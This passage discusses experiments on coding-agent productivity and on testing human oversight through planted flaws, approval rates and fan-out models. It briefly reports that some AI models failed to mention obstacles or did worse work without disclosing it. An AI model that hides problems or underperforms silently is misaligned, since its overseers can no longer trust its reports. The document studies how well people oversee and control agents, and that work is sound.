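All these answers depend on the estimate of 20 hours. An experiment can measure the time instead. Several designs avoid the worst problems that METR encountered, though none avoids all of them.

| What chance decides | What the result shows | Main bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole days or weeks with or without agents | The effect of agents on a normal workload | People save suitable tasks for agent periods, and enthusiasts refuse to join | Half the time without agents |
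| How many agents a person may run | The effect of additional agents | Subagents and orchestrators get round the limit | No comparison with working unaided |
| Who does a fixed bundle of tasks with which tools | The effect on those tasks | The tasks may be unlike real work | Paying skilled people for work nobody needs |
| When each team gets access | The effect during the rollout | Early and late teams influence each other | Some teams wait, and the comparison ends when all have access |
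| Which people get access | The effect on a person's whole output | The control group gets AI elsewhere | Very large samples |

Randomly assigning whole days or weeks to work with or without agents solves the timing problem, because the team needs to record only the hours each person worked and what they finished. Developers can run as many sessions as they like without anyone having to divide a minute among tasks. Weeks work better than days because it is harder to put off an awkward task until next week than until tomorrow. The team should fix its list of tasks beforehand and count each finished piece of work in the period when it was started.

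For a rough idea of precision, suppose output varies from period to period by half its average. With n periods of each kind,

standard error of the difference = 0.5 × √(2 ÷ n)

Ten periods of each kind give a standard error of 22% of average output, which is enough to detect a doubling. Detecting a 20% gain would take about 50 of each, which is feasible if many developers agree to take part and their results are pooled. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers the answer weak evidence, but an experimenter who pays developers much less than that to work without them should expect the keenest users to decline.

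Each week, a team could randomly limit each developer to one, two or four agent sessions at once. Hardly anyone would have to give up AI, so the people who avoided METR's follow-up might join. The result would also help a manager more directly than a comparison with 2021, because few teams are considering going back to working without AI.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) makes a similar comparison without a human supervisor. An agent built programs either alone or with permission to delegate, in which case it started a median of 7 to 10 subagents. When the subagents were as capable as the main agent, delegation raised final scores on one benchmark by 1.2 to 4.7 points across three generations of model, but at several times the cost. At equal cost, it had no advantage. The subagents were all working on one task, whereas a developer with four sessions usually has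 four separate tasks, which should be easier to divide among agents. A human trial would have to count subagents separately from sessions, because a developer limited to one session could still have ten subagents running within it.

**Fixed bundles.** Long and colleagues' test of ParallelPilot, their tool for coordinating agents, shows how to build a bundle that leaves room for parallel work. Sixteen developers each worked on two small applications, one with the tool and one without, in varying order. Each application came with six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets could be done independently, two required changes to the same file, and two had to be done in sequence. Participants finished an average of 5.69 tickets with the tool and 4.19 without it.

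The bundle of six tickets was too small for the better condition, where an average of 5.69 means that most people ran out. Participants also didn't have to review code or merge changes, which is much of the work that limits a real supervisor. Everyone had agents, so the result shows the effect of the tool rather than the effect of having agents.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a model-training script run faster. This task has no natural end, which avoids a ceiling on results. Each participant had eight hours of active time, not counting time spent waiting for an agent. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. METR published the study as a pilot, and it compares two models without including a group that worked unaided. Adding such a group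 would be straightforward in principle, although its members would have to be willing to spend eight hours on the task.

When the task is fixed, workers can't switch to easier or less valuable work. The result therefore doesn't measure the benefit of being able to choose new tasks, and it depends largely on which task is used.

**Staggered access.** Companies often introduce tools to one team at a time. If the order is random, the teams still waiting form a control group, and every team eventually gets the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. An experiment that ends when the code is written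 would miss these changes in review. However, the firms chose when to adopt, so early adopters may have been growing faster anyway.

A sudden loss of access can serve the same purpose. A US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to a weaker model. Hua (2026) tracked 297 of them alongside 8,908 developers who had used the weaker model throughout (*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

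The title is stronger than this outcome can support. About 93% of these developers' pull requests were already being merged within a week, so that share had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A better model might have produced sounder code or saved hours of correction without changing the share merged within a week. The developers did open about as many pull requests during the suspension as before, which is some evidence against a large loss of output. But a count of pull requests is also an imperfect measure, and 19 days is a short period.

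Having no control group is worse still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the whole company's research, so it could only compare Anthropic with its own past. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That share is a judgement, and outsiders can't check how METR reached it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

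Randomising people lets them organise all their work around agents, including which projects they start. The main weakness is that the groups may differ little in how much they use AI. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, the researchers who received Claude Code used AI only a little more than the control group. The shares were 34% against 25% for cleaning data and 42% against 35% for analysis. Even a large benefit to the few people who changed their habits would therefore barely move the group average.

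Output also varies much more between people than between one person's weeks. Cui and colleagues pooled trials with nearly 5,000 developers, and their estimate still had a standard error of 10 percentage points. Most single employers can't run a trial that large. METR adds that this design makes refusals worse, since someone assigned to work without AI must do so for every task.

For a team like the invented developer's, the best choice is probably to randomly assign weeks with and without agents, if people will accept that. If they won't, randomly limiting the number of agents is probably best.

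### Do trials of single tasks understate the gain?

Deng argues that METR's trials may understate what AI can do because they assigned tasks one at a time, while the people who save the most time run several agents at once. The effect would be large on the invented day, when each run takes 12 minutes and needs 7.5 minutes of attention. A developer who waited for each run to finish before starting another would need 48 × 19.5 minutes, or 15.6 hours, for the same work. That is a factor of 20 ÷ 15.6, or 1.3, compared with 3.3 for the developer who works on another session while waiting.

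The argument applies less clearly to the 2025 trial than it seems to. Becker and colleagues let participants work as they normally would, and some worked on several tasks at a time. The hours participants reported would capture any gain from overlapping work if they counted only the time spent on each task, but would hide it if they counted the time from start to finish. In the follow-up, some developers couldn't tell which they were reporting.

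The opposing argument is that parallel agents mostly add work of little value, since the best tasks are already under way in the first session or two. Deng accepts that this is possible, and there is support for it in the sample where 47% of the unaided time was for work that would otherwise have been skipped. But in the invented example, a developer who waits for each run finishes work in six hours that would take 7.7 hours by hand, while one who runs four sessions finishes 20 hours' worth. The parallel day would be no better only if about 12.3 of those 20 hours, or 62%, were worthless and all of the one-session developer's work was useful.

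So the first argument is probably right that timing one task at a time misses a real saving, at least for work with long runs. The second is right that a time savings factor exaggerates the saving's value. The evidence on the size of the saving is poor, because Deng's seven colleagues chose how many agents to run, and neither METR's trials nor Long and colleagues' experiment randomised that number.

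One trial could test both arguments. A manager would first rank the tasks in the team's backlog by value. Weeks would then be randomly assigned so that developers were limited to one agent session at a time in some and had no limit in others. The team would measure the value of the backlog tasks they finished per hour at work. It would record other work separately and, a month later, ask the intended users of that work whether they still use it.

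## Testing whether the worker's oversight works

A trial that varies how many agents developers may run will show how their output changes, but not whether anyone checks the work properly, so oversight needs a separate test.

Most records show only that oversight took place. A team can easily log approvals, minutes of review and the share of agents' output that somebody opened, but a developer can look at a file for five minutes and still miss the mistake in it. Evidence that oversight works comes from its results, such as serious flaws the supervisor found, agents the supervisor stopped before they did damage, and work the supervisor was right to reject. Agents' completion messages are not evidence of quality either. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, or did worse work without disclosing it.

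Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, draw a similar distinction for the law. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. An auditor could check compliance with a list of questions, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. The auditor could also run an experiment to see whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

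The checklist costs little, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers never caught a mistake. An experiment takes research skills and money, its results may not apply to another workplace, and somebody has to decide how often to repeat it. Software teams can run such experiments more easily than most, because they can insert a mistake into a program at any time and their logs record what happens next.

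### Why approval and interruption rates are ambiguous

During the period covered by Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Claude Code users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so the greater use of automatic approval does not by itself show a decline in oversight.

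Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and newcomers may have approved actions by hand only because they hadn't changed the default setting.

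Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, which could also affect the result. If automatic approval makes turns longer, users have more opportunities to interrupt each one, and the rate per turn can rise even if they interrupt no more often per hour. There may also be a selection effect, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less help, or staff may have checked its work less often. The success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

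Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The contrast suggests that users read plans but approve permission requests out of habit, although approving 97% of the requests could be exactly right if 97% of the actions were harmless. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of oversight unless one knows how much of the work deserved approval.

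### Planting ordinary mistakes

Planting known flaws in the work solves this problem. The catch rate is the share of serious flaws that the supervisor finds before accepting the work. Nobody knows how many natural flaws an agent's work contains, but the number of planted ones is known exactly:

catch rate = planted flaws found before acceptance ÷ all planted flaws

The flaws should resemble those that agents really produce, and a team's own record of reverts and bug fixes is the best place to find examples. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that their most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21), ahead of security vulnerabilities (10) and outdated or incorrect context (9). A realistic flaw might be a discount that the program applies twice when a customer returns to the checkout. The program's automatic tests should still pass, or they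 will catch the flaw instead of the worker.

Outside software, omissions matter as much as false statements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well job candidates work with AI. The test contains two kinds of planted error that are common in AI-written summaries: claims that the source doesn't support and omissions of relevant information. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test commercially.

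Asking the agent to make a mistake on purpose works badly. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now use a program to insert the error after the model has replied. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar approach for research. An AI model wrote 36 errors into a paper that agents had produced, and every reviewer received the same corrupted paper and code, whether or not they also had a tool for auditing them.

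Most of the changes under review should be sound. If every change contains a flaw, reviewers will soon search every change for one and do better than they would on a normal day. Planting a flaw in one change out of 12 is a reasonable compromise between realism and speed. Reviewers should give a reason whenever they reject a change, and the rejection should count as a catch only if they identify the planted flaw. If they object to something else, a colleague should check whether the objection is right, because agents make plenty of unplanted mistakes and finding one is not a false alarm.

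The test should randomly assign a developer to run one agent or four on a given day. It should also randomize which flaws appear on which days, so that the difficult ones don't all end up in one condition. It shouldn't fix the time for each review, because additional agents may do harm precisely by leaving the developer less time for each piece.

The team should also score delay, the time between a flaw becoming visible and the supervisor acting on it. On the invented day, agents wait an average of 18 minutes between runs. That does no harm to a finished draft, but it is far too long if an agent is deleting the wrong files. Averaging the delay over only the caught flaws would give too high a score to a supervisor who finds the obvious ones quickly and misses the rest. A better score is the share of all planted flaws that the supervisor catches within a fixed time, such as ten minutes.

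*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers often begin oversight before any work is finished, by choosing settings and reviewing plans. Some of the planted flaws should be in plans so that the test also measures these early checks.

Reviewers should also keep their usual tools. In all 15 trial runs by Peh and colleagues, a model given both a flawed draft and its source corrected every error. If a developer normally asks an AI to review changes first, the test measures the person and the AI reviewer together, and whoever reports the results should say so.

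A planted flaw must never reach customers. Somebody outside the test should keep a list of the flaws, and the software should block any change that still contains one from entering the shared codebase. Developers should know that planted flaws will appear over the coming weeks, but not when. Managers should keep the scores out of performance reviews.

### Catch rate and d′

A catch rate is not enough, because a developer who rejected everything would catch every flaw. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound work that the supervisor wrongly rejects, exposes this strategy. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Psychologists use it to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Its main measure is d′, pronounced "d prime":

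d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. A reviewer who rejects flawed and sound work equally often has a d′ of 0, which is no better than chance. Higher values mean the reviewer tells the two apart more reliably.

Suppose ten developers like the one in the invented day take part in a test where each condition contains 40 flawed changes and 440 sound ones. The results are also invented.

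| Invented result | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws caught | 32 of 40 (80%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected | 44 of 440 (10%) | 44 of 440 (10%) |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Flaws that escaped | 8 | 18 |
| Share of all changes approved | 84% | 86% |

With four agents, the worker misses more than twice as many flaws, but the approval rate rises by only two percentage points. A manager who monitored only approvals would probably not notice the decline in oversight.

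Because d′ also fell, asking people to be stricter won't fully solve the problem. Developers with a d′ of 1.4 could get their catch rate back up to 80% by rejecting more, but they would also reject about 29% of the sound work. To catch 80% while rejecting only 10% of the sound work, they need to tell good work from bad more reliably, for example with more time for each change or better information about it.

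Overall accuracy can hide this difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two AI systems may perform equally well but make different kinds of errors, because one system has changed how much evidence they demand before deciding. Its findings suggest that expertise doesn't protect people from this effect.

How strict a supervisor should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, and if only the costs of errors matter, it reduces to a simple rule. The supervisor should reject a change when

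chance that it is flawed > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of an escaped flaw)

If missing a flaw is 11 times as bad as rejecting good work, the threshold for rejection is a 1 in 12 chance of a flaw, or about 8%. A prototype that nobody else will use can have a much higher threshold than a payment system.

A team can't tell from a lower d′ alone why reviewers missed more flaws. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists things that can prevent people from noticing a problem, including a poor interface, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. Asking reviewers why they missed particular flaws can help the team decide which of these to fix.

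### How many flaws a firm conclusion needs

In the invented result, the catch rate falls by 25 percentage points, but the test contains only 40 flaws in each condition. The 95% margin of error for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 40] ≈ 0.20

The true fall could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 45 points. This is fairly good evidence that oversight got worse, but it doesn't show a manager whether supervising four agents is slightly risky or disastrous. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus 10 points would take about 160 flaws in each condition.

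A team that only wants to know whether the catch rate falls can manage with fewer, as long as the fall is large. The number it needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

flaws in each condition = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true catch rates in the two conditions.

| True catch rate with one agent | True catch rate with four agents | Flaws needed in each condition |
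|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | About 50 |
| 80% | 65% | About 135 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |

Even the small test, with 40 flaws in each condition, takes about 144 working days for one person, or three weeks for a team of ten. With four agents, the invented developer finishes 12 changes a day, so planting a flaw in one change out of 12 gives one flaw a day. With a single agent, only about 18 runs fit into the six hours instead of 48, so the developer finishes between four and five changes a day. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take the team of ten about 12 weeks.

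These formulas treat every catch as independent, which isn't quite true, because some flaws are harder to catch than others and a developer who has just caught one may look more carefully for the rest of the day. Having every developer work in both conditions removes most of the effect of differences between people. A team that can't wait 12 weeks could use special review sessions with more flaws, but people will probably be more alert in those sessions than in their normal work.

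### Vigilance and complacency

Psychologists studied lapses in supervision long before AI agents existed. People who watch for rare, unpredictable signals detect fewer of them over time, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes it as a problem for pilots, whose job has become monitoring systems that rarely fail.

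Automation complacency is a different problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards it, defines it as monitoring an automated system, checking it less often than one should, and performing worse as a result. Complacency is more likely with reliable systems. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

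*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments on the subject, found that complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a faulty system's advice or fail to act because it raised no alarm. An auditor who checks whether overseers have learned about automation bias therefore gets only weak evidence that they resist it.

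Someone with four sessions open works under the kind of load that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. The vigilance decrement may matter less, because a developer moves between reviews, questions and new instructions instead of watching a single display. But the older studies concern cockpits and control rooms, and the effects may not be as large for people supervising agents.

The planted-flaw test can help separate fatigue from load if the time of day at which each flaw appears is also random. If developers catch fewer flaws in the last hour than in the first, whatever the number of agents, fatigue is the likely cause. If they already do worse with four agents than with fewer in the first hour, the load itself is the cause. Breaks would help with fatigue, but reducing the load means running fewer agents or sharing the reviews.

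### Experiments with people who check agents' work

The largest of the recent experiments used planted commands instead of flawed code. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

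Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. One would expect this drop if approval becomes a habit, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Ordinary users refuse 3% of requests, and if the testers refused 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8. That is low, but a reviewer with the same d′ who rejected more readily could have caught 65% of the dangerous commands, while also refusing 35% of the harmless ones. Much of the failure therefore probably came from a strong inclination to approve, and only part from an inability to recognise danger.

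The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic published the experiment to justify making automatic checks the default in its own product. The result is still good evidence that frequent permission requests are a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show how well people review code, because judging a single command is different from reviewing a finished change.

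In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the results of longer tasks. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

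The other two tasks went better, with wrong results in one of nine attempts and five of ten. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors were due to multitasking.

In a later study, 12 other employees judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw some answers with the agent's usual list of steps and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with a link to the evidence. With the new display, people who spotted a wrong answer did so in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display compared with 73%. When people mistook a wrong answer for a right one, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

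The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that accuracy rose slightly only because false alarms fell from two to none.

These counts also show how unstable d′ is in a small study. Because z is infinite for a rate of zero, Peh and colleagues recommend first adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Calculated this way, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2, although the change comes from only two judgements. A team should always publish the counts alongside d′.

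Many participants in an earlier round of the research accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. These results suggest that some of the planted flaws should be hidden behind steps that look reasonable.

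Some teams have recorded real errors instead of planting them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who introduced, noticed and fixed each error in three experiments by a team of one human and several agents. The human noticed 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents. The record consists of corrections and leaves out any error that nobody noticed, so these percentages aren't catch rates in the sense used here. Other agents also caught many errors before the human could.

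None of these studies randomly varied how many agents people supervised, so they don't show how much the catch rate falls as the number rises.

### Does agent design erode oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the trouble with oversight lies in how companies design and deploy agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can follow, and it asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

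Mitchell and colleagues expect the damage to grow over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A developer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the skill needed to review it.

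They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often treat people's approval as a sign that a model did well, and may train later models on it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the organisation. Supervisors could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, and review related actions as a batch instead of one by one. Employers could have people regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between tasks and drop targets that reward volume. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance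 and that people may learn to game it.

The claim that agents demand more attention than people can give fits the experiments well. The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is weaker, because it comes largely from other kinds of automation, chatbot users, and developers' accounts of their own experience. The decline Anthropic measured happened within a single session, so it points to habit or fatigue rather than lost skill.

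A team could test the long-term claim by repeating the planted-flaw test every quarter with the same people and new flaws of similar difficulty. The most informative results would come from mornings when each person supervises only one agent, because people are then rested and not overloaded. If their catch rate falls even then, while the catch rate of a group that still does much of the work by hand stays steady, the supervisors are probably losing skill.

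Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the main objection to their view, that better tools can restore oversight, but they argue that even a good explanation can mislead people and that no interface can fix exhaustion or make up for missing expertise. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support their caution, since a carefully designed display made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. Long and colleagues also found that their tool for coordinating agents did not clearly increase users' sense of control.

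The case for having software do the first review is stronger. An automated check doesn't get tired, and the one Anthropic tested worked as well late in a session as early on. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put an agent's work through several rounds of review by other agents before reading it themselves. They kept the human review because "agents and humans catch different types of errors." Similarly, the X-ray team's agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense.

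How much a person adds depends on the kind of flaw. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them, or 5%, so human approval after the check would have added almost nothing for commands like these. But a person may be the only one who can tell that a working feature isn't what the customer wanted.

An automated first review could also make people more complacent, because the work that reaches them will nearly always be sound. Suppose an automated review catches 60% of serious flaws and the invented team, still running four agents, catches 55% of the rest. Together they catch 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.55, or 82%, slightly more than the developers caught with one agent and no automated review. If the developers come to trust the review and catch only 20% of what it misses, the total falls to 68%. That is still better than the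 55% they would catch without the automated review, but most of the flaws it misses now escape. To measure this effect, the team can plant some flaws after the automated review, so that only the developers can catch them.

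## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

A planted-flaw test measures how many additional serious flaws a supervisor misses as the number of agents rises. To decide how many agents someone should run, a manager also needs to know how much more work gets done. Roboticists worked on a similar question in the early 2000s, when robots had become independent enough for one operator to supervise several.

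### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The operator gives it a direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Two durations describe this robot. Neglect time is how long it works usefully before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. Together they give the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

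attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working, is 1 divided by that share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

On the invented day, each run lasts 12 minutes and needs 7.5 minutes of the developer's attention. One agent therefore takes up 38% of the developer's time (7.5 ÷ (12 + 7.5)), and fan-out is 2.6 (12 ÷ 7.5 + 1).

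Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. If the operator has time for three interactions with other robots while the first works unattended, the operator can manage those three as well, for four in total.

When the robots are coding agents, the "plus one" is idle while the developer attends to it. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that some machines, such as cars, keep working while a person attends to them, while others, such as factory robots during setup, stop. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question is like the factory robot. The developer can therefore keep 2.6 sessions going, but on average only 1.6 agents are working. This matches the average concurrency of 1.6 on the invented day.

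Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing a simulated robot at random and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These estimates were consistently too high. Operators often redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. Developers do both with AI agents, so a team should take run lengths from its logs of real work, not from a vendor's figures for how long an agent can work alone.

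An agent's measured run can be longer than the time it works usefully. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end, so it will have to back out. An agent that misunderstands its instructions in the first minute and works for another 11 minutes has a 12-minute run but a neglect time of about one minute.

The formula applies to identical robots whose work doesn't overlap. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone for long enough while the operator deals with the others. Suppose a developer has one agent that works for an hour and then needs 15 minutes of review, and another that works for 10 minutes and needs 5. Neglect time averages 35 minutes and interaction time 10, which gives a fan-out of 4.5. But these two agents fail the check, because the second stalls whenever the developer reviews the first one's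 work. In software, a stall of a few minutes is usually harmless, so the check is stricter than most teams need. It is still useful because an average fan-out can hide a lot of waiting.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If a slower model took 24 minutes over each of the invented developer's runs, fan-out would rise to 4.2, but the developer would finish no more work. If the developer instead cut review short and spent only three minutes on each run, fan-out would be 5, but they would miss more flaws. Because fan-out depends on how carefully the person is expected to check the work, a team that reports it should state what each review included.

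### Agents that wait unnoticed

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to a robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people who supervise drones, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may have to wait for its operator for three reasons. The operator may be dealing with another drone, may not have noticed that this one needs help, or may be working out what to do. Interaction time already includes the third kind of wait.

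Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or pilot training, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy a series of targets. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of a planning display. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information as a timeline, and the third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

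Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others.

The display with recommendations did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule to avoid busy periods the computer predicted, and they lost track of what the drones were doing. A dashboard for coding agents could cause the same problem if it gives people a plan to keep adjusting.

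Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The experiment showed how waiting changes the prediction, but because every participant supervised four drones, it didn't test whether people could manage the predicted number.

Applying the correction to coding agents takes some judgement. On the invented day, agents wait an average of 18 minutes between runs. If agents never worked while the developer was attending to them, 7.5 of those minutes would be interaction and 10.5 would be extra waiting. The corrected fan-out would be 12 ÷ 18 + 1, or 1.7. But most of the extra waiting occurs only because the developer opened four sessions, and it would largely disappear with two. Waiting is also almost harmless for a coding agent, whereas a drone that waits may miss its target or fly into danger.

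A wait reduces a developer's capacity only when an agent has stopped and the developer, unaware of it, isn't doing anything else useful. Cummings and Mitchell likewise counted unnoticed waits only when the operator was inactive. If the hypothetical developer lost three minutes per run this way, fan-out would be 12 ÷ 10.5 + 1, or about 2.1. Measuring such waits requires prompts or screen recordings as well as logs.

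### One repairer and several machines

Factories faced this problem long before anyone supervised robots. A 1957 study modelled one repairman looking after several machines in the British cotton industry. Each machine runs until it stops, then waits for the repairman to become free and fix it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can predict how much such a group of machines will produce. For agents, a run corresponds to the machine's running time, and the developer's attention corresponds to the repair.

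If every run and every spell of attention has the same length, two limits apply. A single agent can complete one run every 19.5 minutes, or about 18 in six hours. The developer can attend to one run every 7.5 minutes, or 48 in six hours:

runs in six hours = the smaller of (number of agents × 360 ÷ 19.5) and (360 ÷ 7.5)

The two limits meet at 2.6 agents, so fan-out is the number of agents at which the developer becomes fully busy, and any agents added beyond that only wait.

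Real runs vary in length, so sometimes three agents stop at once and sometimes none needs anything. The standard queueing model assumes that a run is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted, and makes the same assumption about spells of attention. The share of time that the developer has nothing to attend to is then 1 ÷ S, where S is calculated one agent at a time:

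S for N agents = 1 + N × (interaction time ÷ neglect time) × S for N − 1 agents

The calculation starts with S = 1 for no agents. With one agent, S is 1 + 0.625 = 1.625, so the developer is free 62% of the time and busy 38%. The table gives results for the invented developer's six hours.

| Agents | Runs, if all lengths are equal | Session time not spent working, if lengths are equal | Runs, if lengths vary | Developer's time occupied, if lengths vary |
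|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 38% | 18 | 38% |
| 2 | 37 | 38% | 32 | 67% |
| 3 | 48 | 47% | 41 | 85% |
| 4 | 48 | 60% | 45 | 94% |
| 5 | 48 | 68% | 47 | 98% |
| 6 | 48 | 73% | 48 | More than 99% |

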